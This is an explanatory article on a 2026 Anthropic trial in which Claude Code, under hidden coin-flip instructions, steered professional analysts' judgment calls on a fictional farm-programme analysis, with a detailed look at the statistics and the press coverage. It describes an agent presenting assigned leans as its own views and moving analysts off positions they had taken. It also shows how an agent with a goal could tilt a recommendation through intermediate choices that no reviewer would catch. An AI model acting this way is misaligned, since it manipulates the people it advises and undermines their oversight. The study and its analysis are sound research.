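# Anthropic's 2026 study of how an AI agent shaped experts' judgment calls

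## The study and the reports about it

On 27 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, which reports a randomized trial of how an AI agent affects the decisions of the experts who work with it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. The trial used Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, which writes and runs analysis code in conversation with the user. Fifty professional analysts used it to evaluate an advisory programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. On each of several decisions along the way, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices in writing, 15% of them mentioned the agent.

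Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, and Herdağdelen is in its fellows programme. The company's Alignment team also published a shorter account for general readers, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

The agent received the result of each coin flip in its system prompt, the instructions a model gets before a conversation begins, which the user normally does not see. The option the coin flip picked is the agent's assigned lean. The agent was instructed to argue for it honestly, and participants did not know it had been assigned.

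### What the two numbers count

The 86% figure is a share of decisions. Each of the 50 participants faced four analytical decisions, such as whether to measure a farm's productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. The follow rate is the share of these decisions, about 200 in total, on which the person's choice matched the agent's lean. Two news reports misstated it as a share of participants. Wright's article for the technology site Gizmodo, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (2026), gives the figure correctly in the body, but the line under the headline reads "86% of participants followed Claude's advice". The summary line of *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, translates as "AI led 86% of the experts astray".

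The difference matters because very different groups of people could produce the same 86%. The figure would be 86% if 43 of the 50 analysts had sided with the agent on all four decisions and the other seven on none. It would also be 86% if 22 analysts had sided with the agent every time and the other 28 on three of the four decisions. In that case, more than half of the analysts would have overruled the agent once, but nobody would have ignored it entirely.

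A match between an analyst's choice and the agent's lean does not mean that the agent caused the choice. Some analysts would have picked the favoured option without the agent, so the match rate would be 50% even if the agent had no influence. To isolate the agent's effect, Herdağdelen and colleagues also compared choices under opposite leans and reported a difference of 72 percentage points.

The 15%, by contrast, counts people, so subtracting it from the 86% is meaningless. After the task, the analysts were asked in a questionnaire why they had chosen one option over the other in each decision. About one in seven mentioned the agent in at least one answer. The rest did not deny its influence by leaving it out. They were asked for their reasons, not where those reasons came from, so an analyst who wrote that yield per hectare is the cleaner measure had answered the question.

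An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave real-estate professionals property listings with manipulated prices. The professionals anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, while the professionals largely denied it and cited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgment. Anthropic's 15% figure does not measure how many of its analysts would have denied outright that they were influenced.

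Some of the coverage, such as Turner's (2026) blog post *AI advice and expert judgment*, kept to the count and gave the share of analysts who "mentioned the AI in any explanation". Wright wrote that 15% "credited the AI agent as being an influencing factor", which claims more, since a person can mention a tool without crediting it with any influence. 新智元 described the figure as the share who "admitted" that the ideas came from the AI. That word conflicts with the article's main point, that the analysts sincerely took the agent's ideas for their own, because people can only admit what they know.

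### Deferral and overreliance

Yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost are both sensible measures of how a farm is doing. Choosing between them is a judgment call, a decision on which the evidence allows more than one defensible answer. The choice depends on the priors of whoever makes it, meaning the assumptions and leanings that a person or model brings to the evidence.

Most research on AI advice has studied a different sort of decision. It focuses on overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice from an AI, and researchers can only count cases of it when they know the right answer. Medicine has many decisions with a right answer. A woman screened for breast cancer either has it or does not, so researchers can score a doctor's reading of her mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when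 the AI made incorrect suggestions or missed a cancer. Knowing the right answer also makes it easy to define the opposite failure, underreliance, where a person overrides advice that was right.

None of this works for a judgment call. If the agent recommends yield per hectare and the analyst agrees, there is no error to count. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), KIberblick's German account of the study, points out that a colleague who reviews the finished analysis for mistakes will not find one either.

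Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore ask whether analysts defer to the agent, letting its preference settle decisions that are nominally their own. Research on overreliance compares people's choices with the right answer, whereas this study compares them with a coin flip. The flip carries no information about which measure suits the farms better, so if the analysts' choices follow it, the agent's preference is settling questions that the analysts were supposed to decide.

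Deferral in this sense can mean that an analyst weighed the agent's argument and found it convincing, or that the analyst just went along because the agent had already written the code. The follow rate is the same in both cases, and it is unclear from the paper's abstract which happened.

Two defensible options can lead to opposite conclusions, so it can matter which one the agent suggests. According to 新智元, each choice in the trial could shift the estimated benefit of the farm programme by several percentage points, and the board that wanted the advice had set a threshold of about a 3% to 4% gain. In a single analysis where little depends on the choice, an analyst without a strong view probably loses little by taking the agent's suggestion, much as she might take a colleague's.

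The number of people using the same model also matters. A hundred analysts who each ask a different colleague will hear many different leanings, but a hundred who ask the same model may all hear the same one. Wright quotes the paper: "Apparent consensus may then reflect the model's priors rather than independent judgment". A reader who saw a hundred reports agree would naturally take the agreement as evidence, even though the reports might mostly be repeating the model's leaning.

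Wright also linked the study to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. The idea grew out of studies in aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system failed to detect it. In a commission error, the person follows an inappropriate automated instruction. Both errors presuppose a right answer, as overreliance does, so the formal definition fits the trial badly. The looser everyday sense fits better, since analysts may well have accepted the agent's recommendation instead of working through the alternatives, but the follow rate alone does not show whether they did.

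### Why Anthropic asked

AI systems have become good at work that somebody can check, such as code that has to pass tests. As agents take over more of that work, more of what remains for experts is judgment calls, such as which analytical approach to take, how to read ambiguous evidence, and what to recommend to the people in charge. Anthropic opens its post with the usual assumption that experts who hand their work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

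The paper warns that experts may already have stopped making judgment calls themselves, perhaps without knowing it. The priors of AI models would then settle consequential questions in science and policy, although nobody chose those priors for that purpose. The paper extends this concern to AI safety research. The problem there is somewhat circular, because researchers who study whether models behave well increasingly use models in their work. If they defer to the models on judgment calls, a model's leanings can enter the evidence about models.

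Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI governance frameworks require the people who use high-risk AI systems to keep meaningful control and make the final decisions. This arrangement is commonly called a "human in the loop". They argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Guidelines and interface messages tell users to audit, review and double-check, but the products give them almost no means of doing it well. Their position paper, published in August 2026, draws on earlier work about automation and reports no trial of its own. Anthropic's study appeared two months later and tested one part of the problem experimentally, namely whose preference a decision reflects when a human formally makes it.

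Organisations treat a signature under a recommendation as a sign that a competent person has thought the matter through. According to KIberblick, the authors conclude that the signature is weaker evidence of independent judgment if the signatory has mostly followed an AI agent.

### How the press worded the result

Turner wrote on 1 November that nearly every technology podcast he listens to had discussed the study that week, including *Hard Fork*. Alex Imas, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago who also directs AI economics research at Google DeepMind, called it "one of the most important pieces of social science" on people and AI that he had seen in some time.

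The wording grew stronger as the story spread. Gizmodo wrote in its headline that AI can "easily" hack expert judgment, and Wright closed by advising readers to remember, whenever they use a chatbot, that their minds are being hacked. The Chinese technology site IT之家 wrote that AI was quietly leading experts astray (*AI悄悄"带偏"专家*, 2026). "Astray" implies that there was a correct path, but both options in the study were defensible. 新智元 ran the strongest headline, announcing a real-life "thought stamp" and AI control over 86% of top experts' key decisions. The thought stamp comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, where a machine imprints beliefs on people's brains. The article also compares the experiment to *Inception*, a film about planting an idea in a sleeper's mind. Turner illustrated his much calmer post with a still from the same film.

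All of these accounts agree that the agent swayed the experts, meaning that the same analysts would often have chosen differently if the agent had leaned the other way. The accounts could still differ on how far the influence reached, particularly whether it extended from the four analytical decisions to the final recommendation about the farm programme.

Many of the reports also describe the experts as unaware. KIberblick's headline says they followed the agent without noticing, and Wright wrote that they presented Claude's analyses as their own "apparently completely unconsciously". The experts did not know that a coin flip had set the agent's lean, because the researchers hid it. By Wright's account, six participants worked out that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected the coin flip. The experts could see the agent's recommendations, which came up in a conversation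 they were conducting. The word "unconsciously" would be justified only if they did not realise how much those recommendations moved them.

The most serious charge is manipulation. 新智元 makes it and attributes to Imas a remark, given in Chinese, that calls the result a classic case of it. KIberblick takes nearly the opposite view. Under the subheading "no trick, just one side", it says the agent deceived no one and influenced the analysts by "making the case for only one option". The dispute is partly about the facts and partly about what counts as manipulation. Readers who think it requires falsehood will want to know whether the agent told the analysts anything untrue, while those who think a concealed purpose is enough will look first at the system prompt, which the researchers wrote and kept from the participants.

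## How the experiment was set up

### The analysts

Herdağdelen and colleagues recruited 61 professional data analysts from a pre-screened pool. Fifty of them did the task with the agent whose system prompt contained the coin flips, and 11 worked without it for comparison. According to 新智元, all 50 were fluent in Python or R, programming languages common in data analysis, and had passed a test of causal inference, the set of statistical methods for working out what caused an outcome. If farms that take advice have better harvests, for example, analysts can use these methods to estimate how much of the difference is due to the advice.

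The 50 experts varied considerably in experience. Ninety per cent rated themselves "proficient" or "expert", and 65% had either a postgraduate degree or more than six years of experience. That 65% may include people who had just finished a master's programme, and the other 35% had neither qualification. KIberblick adds that just under a third had worked in analysis for two years at most. 新智元 therefore overstates their expertise by calling them "top experts". The screening test is better evidence of competence than the self-ratings, and it suggests that even the junior participants understood the methods they were choosing between.

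The participants had experience with the method but knew much less about farming, which KIberblick lists among the limitations the paper acknowledges. This probably matters more for some decisions than for others. On how to measure a farm's productivity, for example, a data analyst from a bank or a hospital would probably be easier to persuade than an agricultural economist, who might already have a firm view.

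The analysts worked for about an hour in a browser-based version of the code editor VS Code. There they could talk to Claude Code, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at a high reasoning setting, so the model reasoned at length before answering. The researchers supplied this workspace, so they could write the system prompt and log each conversation.

### The Greenfields task

Each participant played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that offers its members an advisory service. The service is voluntary, and about 40% of members have signed up. IT之家 says the cooperative subsidises the service and 新智元 describes it as paid, so presumably the farms cover part of the cost. The board wants a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before it expands the service, but it has not said how to measure productivity.

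The analysts received data on the farms and had to submit a structured report. It included a point estimate (a single best figure for the programme's effect), a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) and, at the end, a recommendation to the board.

The data were observational, meaning the farms had decided for themselves whether to join. Farms that pay for advice may be larger or more ambitious than their neighbours, or they may be in trouble, so the advice is only one possible reason for any difference in their harvests. Separating its effect from the others is difficult, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it.

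The researchers generated the data artificially, so no real farms depended on the answer. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (2026), Jana Lasser, a researcher at the University of Graz, calls the task "relatively low-stakes" and "pretty value-neutral", and suspects that people are easier to sway when a task matters less to them. If she is right, an analyst advising a real board would follow the agent less often. The trial cannot test this, since everyone did the same task. But a real analyst with a deadline and five other projects might look less closely at the agent's suggestions than a study participant does.

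### Four decisions with two defensible answers

Lasser was not surprised by the trial's result, because scientists have long known how much findings are affected by "researcher degrees of freedom", the many choices researchers make when they collect and analyse data. Each choice may be legitimate, yet a different one could have produced a different result. The Greenfields analysts faced four such choices in making their estimate.

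They had to pick a measure of productivity. Crop yield per hectare is simple and shows what the land produces. However, a farm can raise it by buying more fertiliser or hiring more people, which may leave the farmer no better off. Yield per unit of operating cost accounts for the extra spending, but it also moves with prices, so a farm can look more productive just because diesel became cheaper.

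They also had to decide how to compare farms that joined with those that did not. An adjusted comparison of levels compares the two groups' productivity after correcting statistically for known differences, such as farm size. This works if the data include every difference that matters. If the farms that joined also had better managers, and the data do not measure management, the programme's estimated effect will include the effect of better management.

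The alternative, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose that farms in the programme went from 5.0 to 5.4 tonnes per hectare while the others went from 4.5 to 4.7. The first group gained 0.4 tonnes and the second 0.2, so the programme's estimated effect is the remaining 0.2 tonnes. Better management no longer distorts the result if it gave the farms the same advantage before and after they joined. But the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. If many farms joined after an unusually bad harvest, they would probably have recovered anyway, and the estimate would include that recovery as a benefit of the advice.

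Another decision was which farms the estimate should cover. The data are most informative about the enrolled farms, because only they received the advice. However, the board is considering offering it to all members, and the farms that haven't enrolled may have the least to gain. An estimate for the full membership would better answer the board's question, but the analyst must make assumptions about farms that never took part.

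Finally, the analysts had to choose how to weight the farms. Counting each farm equally gives the effect on the average farm, which makes sense if the cooperative exists to serve its members equally. Weighting by production gives large farms more influence and comes closer to the effect on the cooperative's total harvest. If the advice mainly helps small farms, the programme looks better with equal weights.

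Three of these decisions (the measure, the farms covered and the weights) change what the analyst is estimating. Data can't show that yield per hectare is the correct meaning of "productivity", because that depends on what the board cares about. In a real project the analyst could ask the board. The comparison method affects how the analyst estimates the chosen quantity. The researchers generated the data, so they presumably know the programme's true effect, and one method may come closer to it than the others. The analysts couldn't look up the true effect, so choosing a method was still a judgment call for them.

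### How one choice can cross the threshold

A small example shows how much can depend on these decisions. Its numbers are invented, except for the 40% enrolment and the board's threshold.

Suppose that before the programme, a typical enrolled farm harvested 5 tonnes per hectare at an operating cost of $1,000 per hectare. The advisers recommend more fertiliser, and the harvest rises to 5.3 tonnes and the cost to $1,040. For simplicity, suppose too that the programme is the only cause of both changes. Yield per hectare has risen by 6%, well above the threshold. Yield per $1,000 of operating cost has risen from 5 tonnes to about 5.1, a gain of 1.9%, which is below the threshold. Whether an analyst tells the board that the programme passed or failed therefore depends on which measure the analyst chose.

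The same can happen if both analysts agree on yield per hectare but disagree about which farms to cover. Suppose the farms that haven't enrolled would gain only 0.5% from the advice, because those with the most to gain signed up first. The average gain across the full membership is then 40% of 6% plus 60% of 0.5%, or 2.7%.

| Measure | Farms covered | Estimated gain | Board's threshold of 3–4% |
|---|---|---|---|
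| Yield per hectare | Enrolled farms | 6.0% | Passed |
| Yield per operating cost | Enrolled farms | 1.9% | Missed |
| Yield per hectare | Full membership | 2.7% | Missed |

None of these analyses contains a mistake. Each differs from the first in only one choice, and the analysts in the trial made four choices. An agent with the goal of ending the programme would not need to argue against it. It could recommend yield per operating cost early in the session, and the resulting calculation would favour ending the programme.

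### The final recommendation

Once they had the estimate, the analysts could recommend rolling the programme out, discontinuing it or, as a compromise, trying it for another year. For this question too, a coin flip decided whether the agent leaned towards rolling the programme out or discontinuing it.

The recommendation is harder to score than the analytical decisions because analysts could compromise by recommending another year's trial, which matches neither of the agent's possible leans. The 50% benchmark therefore does not apply to the recommendation. A clearer measure is how much more often analysts recommended a rollout when the agent favoured one than when it did not.

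By this point in the session the analyst also has less freedom in what she recommends. If her estimate is 6% and the board wants 3% to 4%, she would need a good reason to recommend ending the programme. The researchers planned to check whether the agent could get analysts to make recommendations like this anyway, so one of the measures they registered was how often analysts recommended a policy that did not fit their own estimate.

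### The coin flips and the hidden instructions

Each participant had a separate virtual coin flip for each of the five decisions, so two analysts' agents might both favour yield per hectare while one favoured difference-in-differences and the other favoured the comparison of levels. The four analytical decisions alone allowed 16 combinations.

For each analyst, the researchers flipped a separate coin for each decision to set which way the agent leaned. The lean on one decision was therefore unrelated to the leans on the others, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. A single flip per analyst would have produced only two versions of the agent, each with a fixed set of leans. If analysts with one version had then estimated a larger benefit, the researchers could not have told which lean was responsible.

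According to 新智元, the system prompt then told the agent to treat each lean as its own core view, bring it up unprompted when the analysis reached that decision, and defend it with the strongest argument the data would support. If an analyst asked for help comparing the two groups of farms, an agent with a lean towards difference-in-differences would recommend that method and might correctly explain that it removes lasting differences between the farms. An agent with the opposite lean would recommend adjusting for those differences and might warn, also correctly, that farms often join such programmes after a bad year.

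The prompt also prohibited the agent from lying, making up data or hiding unfavourable results, and allowed it to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The paper calls this making the "best honest case" for the lean. The agent probably rarely used the permission to change its position, because the researchers had picked decisions on which both options were defensible. Neither 新智元 nor KIberblick mentions any duty to present the case for the other option.

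These rules partly settle the dispute over manipulation. If manipulation requires false claims about the evidence, the instructions ruled it out. However, they also told the agent to present the result of a coin flip as its own view. An analyst who hears that Claude prefers yield per hectare will naturally assume that Claude reached that view by looking at this cooperative.

How much this matters depends on how the analyst used the advice. An analyst who considered the argument on its merits lost little by not knowing that a coin had picked the recommendation, since a good argument for yield per hectare is equally good whoever makes it and why. But one who thought "Claude is usually right about these things" and accepted the recommendation without weighing the argument was relying on an assessment that Claude had never made. The researchers could hardly have warned analysts about the coin,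 because people who knew about it would presumably stop treating the recommendation as advice.

The agent's instructions also limit what the trial can show about ordinary use. KIberblick notes that the agent was explicitly told to take a side. Claude Code normally has no such instruction at work, and may state its preferences less firmly or wait to be asked. The trial measures what happens when an agent pushes for one option, but not how often agents do so on their own.

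### Why the coin flips matter

Without the coin flips, agreement between the analysts and Claude would be hard to interpret, because Claude has learned from the same textbooks and papers as the analysts. If 80% of analysts prefer yield per hectare anyway and Claude always recommends it, the analysts will agree with Claude 80% of the time even if they all ignore its advice.

Assigning the recommendation at random breaks this link. Now a random half of the analysts have an agent that recommends yield per operating cost, while the other half have one that recommends yield per hectare. If the recommendations have no influence, 80% of the analysts in each half still choose yield per hectare. That choice counts as agreement in one half and disagreement in the other, so the agreement rates are 80% and 20%, which average 50%. The average would be the same however popular yield per hectare was to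 begin with.

If the agent's recommendation influences analysts, the two halves will choose differently. For example, 95% might choose yield per hectare when the agent recommends it, but only 35% when it recommends the alternative. The coin flip is the only systematic difference between the halves, and it does not depend on an analyst's experience, opinions or trust in AI, so any imbalance in these is due to chance. Apart from such chance variation, the gap of 60 percentage points must come from the agent's lean. A diagram in Anthropic's post, which Turner reproduces, defines the effect of the lean as the gap between the two groups in the share who choose a given option.

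This gap is the flip rate, and it is closely related to the follow rate. In the invented example, the analysts followed the agent 95% of the time in one half and 65% in the other, which makes 80% on average. When the halves are equal in size, the follow rate is always 50% plus half of the flip rate:

follow rate = 50% + (flip rate ÷ 2)

The study's two main figures fit this formula, since 50 plus half of 72 is 86. They are the same finding on two scales, although 新智元 presents the 72 points as a stricter test than the 86%. The flip rate is easier to read as an effect because zero means no effect.

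Coin flips determined which way the agent leaned, so the difference in the experts' judgments can be attributed to that lean. The conversation logs are needed to tell whether the agent persuaded them.

### The late registration

The researchers wrote their analysis plan before seeing any data and registered it with the Open Science Framework, a public service where scientists can deposit such plans with a date. This guards against the problem of researcher degrees of freedom, in which researchers try several ways of analysing the data and report the one with the most striking result, perhaps without fully realising it.

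According to KIberblick, the researchers registered the plan after 17 participants had already started. That is about a third of the sample if all 17 were among the 50 who used the agent. The first sessions could therefore have influenced the plan. For example, the researchers might have noticed that analysts gave in whenever the agent objected, and then made that one of their hypotheses. There is no evidence that they did, and they may not have looked at any results before registering the plan.

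The plan covered four quantities, and its late date matters more for some than for others. The most important is the flip rate on the four analytical decisions. The researchers had little room to adjust this analysis, because a coin flip assigned the leans and the obvious approach is to compare the choices made under opposite leans. It is also hard to see how a convenient choice of test could create a gap of 72 points. The effect of the lean on the final recommendation is almost as simple to analyze, except for how to treat the people who recommended another year's trial.

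Measuring whether analysts' recommendations fit their own estimates requires more judgment. The board's threshold is a range, so somebody has to decide whether a gain of 3.5% is a reason to roll out the programme or to end it.

The fourth quantity, how often analysts abandoned a side they had already taken, leaves even more room for judgment. To count these cases, someone has to read the logs and decide what taking a side means. An analyst who writes "let's use yield per hectare" has clearly taken one, but an analyst who writes "I suppose we could look at yield per hectare" may only be thinking aloud. Researchers who had read some of the early conversations could have drawn the line, even unintentionally, where it gave a clearer result. Repeating the analysis without the first 17 participants would be a simple check.

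## How often the analysts' choices followed the agent

Herdağdelen and colleagues found large effects of the agent's lean in two of their four registered tests. The lean shifted the analysts' choices on the four analytical decisions and led analysts to abandon positions they had already taken. The other two tests, on the final recommendation, showed smaller effects in the same direction, which could plausibly be due to chance.

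| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 | 60 to 83 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 | roughly 30 to 75 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 | roughly −1 to 35 |
| Recommending a policy that did not fit one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 | roughly −5 to 51 |

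A p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the lean made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 0.05. 新智元 gives the interval for the first result. The other three are approximations from the p-values or, for switching, from the number of cases. The last two intervals include zero, so those results are compatible with no effect.

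### The analytical decisions

The 72-point flip rate is the 86% follow rate on another scale. About 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent leaned towards it and about 14% when it leaned the other way, a difference of 72 points. If no analyst ever rejected an option just because the agent leaned towards it, then in 72% of the decisions the analyst would have gone whichever way the agent leaned, and in the other 28% the analyst would have made the same choice regardless. The agent's lean was chosen by coin flip, so it matched the analyst's choice by chance in about half of that 28%, or 14% of all decisions. Adding this 14% to the 72% gives the follow rate of 86%. 新智元's headline says that AI controlled 86% of the key decisions, but that figure includes the chance matches.

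The follow rate was high on every decision. According to 新智元, it was 92% for the productivity measure, 90% for how to weight the farms, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for which farms to cover. The corresponding flip rates range from just over 60 to just over 80 points, so no single decision is responsible for the result.

The analysts resisted most on the decisions about difference-in-differences and about whether to estimate an effect for the people who received a treatment or for everyone. Both are standard topics in causal inference. The analysts gave way more often on how to measure a farm's productivity and how much a large farm should count, where their training helped them less. Perhaps people hold out better on questions they have met before. But the gap between 92% and 82% is only about five analysts out of 50, and none of the four registered tests compared the decisions,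 so it would take another trial to establish the pattern.

### Analysts who had already taken a side

One objection to the 86% is that the analysts had nothing to lose by following the agent. Both options were defensible, and the agent was ready to write the code for the one it recommended, so an analyst with no view on how to weight farms had no reason to disagree. If all 200 or so decisions were like that, the trial would mainly have shown that people accept reasonable suggestions about things they don't care about.

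The switching test partly addresses this objection, because it covers only analysts who did have a view. 新智元 reports 38 cases in which the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts then switched to the other option 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. The difference between these rounded figures is 54 percentage points, but the paper reports 53.

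The 6% is the baseline for comparison because people sometimes change their minds without any pressure. An analyst might propose yield per hectare, then switch to another measure after looking at the cost data. If that happened in half of all cases, a switching rate of 60% under disagreement would be unremarkable.

Of the analysts who initially preferred option A, about 94% ended up choosing it if the agent agreed, and about 40% if the agent disagreed. This 54-point gap is the flip rate for analysts who had already stated a preference, compared with 72 points for all decisions together. So the agent had somewhat less influence on analysts who had taken a side, but still a lot.

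In one of these cases, the analyst gave up choices they had apparently thought about. Tamkin described on X how this participant spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before turning to the agent. Claude Code built the model as asked, then argued for the other option on two of the decisions. The analyst's full reply was "Okay, let use you recomendation".

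In the switching test, too, chance decided whether the agent agreed or disagreed with the analyst, because the coin flip had set the agent's lean before the analyst said anything. Analysts the agent disagreed with should therefore not have been more easily swayed, on average, than those it agreed with.

However, the number of cases is small. The published percentages are consistent with 12 switches in 20 cases of disagreement and 1 switch in 18 cases of agreement, so the finding probably rests on about a dozen changes of mind. Some of the 38 cases may also come from the same analyst, which would make the result less certain than if all 38 were independent.

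The cases are also self-selected, since the analysts decided whether to speak first. Those who did may have held firmer views than the rest. If so, 60% is, if anything, an underestimate of how often people give up an opinion when an agent argues against it. But some of them may have held their preference only weakly, or may have been thinking aloud, and switching to the agent's choice would have been nearly as easy for them as following it from the start. The 38 cases don't show which was more common.

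The objection still largely holds for the other 160 or so decisions, since many of those analysts may have had no preference to give up. But even when an analyst had no preference between two measures of productivity, the choice could matter to the cooperative, because it could push the estimate above or below the threshold for expanding the programme and so change the recommendation. The board would bear the consequences of a careless choice.

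### The final recommendation

The analysts' recommendations seem to have followed the agent much less than their four analytical decisions did. According to 新智元, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout when the agent favoured one, and 36% did so when it favoured ending the programme. The paper reports a difference of 17 points, which matches these figures allowing for rounding. The p-value was 0.069, meaning that if the agent had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one trial in 14.

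The true effect could well be larger or smaller than 17 points. Simply comparing 54% with 36% in two groups of 25 would give a p-value of about 0.2. The registered test gave 0.069, so it probably used more information than these two percentages. It may have adjusted for other differences between analysts, or treated another year's trial as a halfway answer. Either would be reasonable, but the 0.069 would then depend partly on how the researchers set up the test.

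The remaining registered test measured how often analysts made recommendations that did not fit their own estimates. The agent's lean raised that rate by 23 points, which is presumably the difference between analysts whose agent argued against their estimate and those whose agent argued in line with it. The interval runs from slightly below zero to about 50 points, so analysts may stick to their estimates whatever the agent recommends, or they may often drop them.

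KIberblick reports that the authors warn against treating the recommendation result as an all-clear. One reason is that a non-significant result in a small trial is weak evidence that there is no effect. Another is the timing of the recommendation.

### Why the recommendation's own lean mattered less

The analysts gave way to the agent on four decisions in a row but seemed more independent on the fifth, probably because the fifth left little room for judgment. The board had asked for a gain of 3% to 4%, and by this point each analyst had an estimate. 新智元 reports that the researchers thought the answer then depended mostly on whether the estimate cleared that threshold.

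The 17 points measure only the influence the agent added at the last step, after it had already influenced the estimate. A separate coin flip set the agent's lean for each decision, so the analysts whose agent favoured a rollout and those whose agent favoured ending the programme had received, on average, the same mix of leans on the measure, the method, the farms and the weights. Those earlier leans affected both groups' estimates alike, so their effect cancels out when the two groups are compared.

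This can be small even if the agent is very persuasive, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, whatever the agent favours, 40 out of 100 analysts have estimates well above the threshold and recommend a rollout, while another 40 have estimates well below it and recommend ending the programme. The other 20 have estimates of around 3% to 4%, and 17 of them side with the agent. Then 57 analysts recommend a rollout if the agent favours one, and 43 do if it favours ending the programme.

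The agent's lean on the recommendation then has an effect of 14 points, close to the 17 in the trial, even though the agent persuaded nearly everyone who was still undecided. The agent may also have determined most of the other 80 recommendations much earlier, by influencing the choices that put those estimates above or below the threshold.

### Predicting the recommendation from the coin flips

In an exploratory analysis, which they had not specified in advance, the researchers used the agent's leans to predict each analyst's recommendation and were right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time.

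The prediction used only the leans on the four analytical decisions. It left out the lean on the recommendation, the options the analysts chose, and the estimates they calculated. Coin flips had set the four leans before the analyst opened the data. If those leans are enough to predict four out of five recommendations, then a good part of the advice to the board was decided before anyone looked at the farm data.

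The analysis covers only the analysts who recommended a rollout or ending the programme, not those who chose another year's trial. That leaves about 37 of the 50 analysts, an estimate based on the published percentages. About 45% of the 50, or 22 or 23 people, recommended a rollout. They must be the 61% majority in this analysis, because if they were the 39% minority, it would include more than 50 people.

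In a group of that size, 82% is about 30 correct predictions and 61% is about 23, so the leans improved the prediction for seven or eight people. That is a noticeable improvement, but it is based on far fewer cases than the flip rate, which comes from 200 decisions.

The abstract doesn't explain how the researchers turned the leans into predictions, which also matters. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, so there were only two or three analysts for each on average. If the "prediction" for each combination were chosen after the fact, as the majority answer among its analysts, it would always be right for a combination with one analyst. Over the whole group, such predictions would be right about three-quarters of the time even if the leans had no influence.

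The 82% figure would be fairly impressive if it came from a simple method, such as counting how many of the four leans tend to raise the estimate, or from a method the researchers tested on analysts whose recommendations had not been used to build it. Both approaches leave much less room for overstating accuracy. With a more complex method tested on the same recommendations used to build it, 82% would be close to what chance produces.

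Even so, there is good reason to think the leans affected the recommendation, because most of the steps linking the two are supported by evidence other than the 82%. The registered test showed that the leans changed the analytical choices. Each of those choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board had told the analysts which estimates to count as a success. Unless most analysts ignored the board's threshold, some of the agent's influence must have reached the recommendation. The 82% is a first attempt to measure how much.

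KIberblick concludes that whoever steers the intermediate steps also steers the result. A manager is therefore unlikely to detect this steering by checking the last step, because the recommendation usually follows from the estimate.

### The size of the sample

Fifty analysts are enough to support the main result. An 86% follow rate is about 172 matches in 200 decisions, where chance would give about 100. Four decisions by one analyst are less informative than four by different people, since someone who is easily persuaded once is probably easily persuaded again. But no sensible allowance for this would bring the result close to chance. The flip rate's interval of 60 to 83 points corresponds to a follow rate of 80% to about 92%.

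The small sample weakens the other results more. It is the main reason that the two tests on the recommendation are inconclusive and that the switching test and the 82% prediction depend so much on a few people.

Even if 5,000 analysts had evaluated the same farm programme with the same model, the trial could not have shown whether the flip rate is similar for a medical statistician working on a real drug trial, or for an agent with a different manner. The larger sample would only have made the estimate for the farm programme task almost exact.

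IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Sample size matters most for these comparisons between different kinds of analyst. The trial could have detected only a very large difference, so the result does not show that expertise offers no protection.

If the researchers split the analysts into the 25 most experienced and the 25 least experienced, the flip rate in each half would have a margin of error of about 16 points, based on the interval for the whole sample. The difference between the halves would have a margin of about 23 points. If experience cut the flip rate from 82 points to 62, a difference well worth knowing about, the trial would more likely than not have failed to show it. An uneven split, such as comparing the least experienced third with everyone else, would be slightly less precise.

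The analysts also had fairly similar knowledge in the areas that may matter most. All of them knew causal inference, and few are likely to have known much about farming. Most followed the agent despite their training, but the trial cannot show how differently complete beginners or agricultural economists would have chosen.

Another experiment from the same month found that expertise did make a difference. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science take a hiring test from a major US company. All of them used the same AI agent and said their thoughts aloud as they worked. Participants who handed more of the work to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, even though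 this meant finishing less.

With only 20 participants, that study can estimate the size of a difference even less precisely, and thinking aloud may make people more careful. Still, the two findings are compatible. Scrutiny can catch an invalid solution, but an expert could confirm that every line of the agent's difference-in-differences code is correct and still be using the method chosen by coin flip.

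## What the session records show about why they followed

The best evidence on why the analysts followed the agent is the log of what each analyst typed and what Claude replied before the analyst chose.

### Who spoke first

KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst took one. Analysts took a side first in 19%, the 38 cases used in the switching test. In the remaining 4% or so, the agent may never have stated a side, or the order may have been unclear.

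The 77% is partly due to how the agent was instructed, which was to raise each lean without being asked. Analysts could speak first only if they already had a view when the analysis reached that decision.

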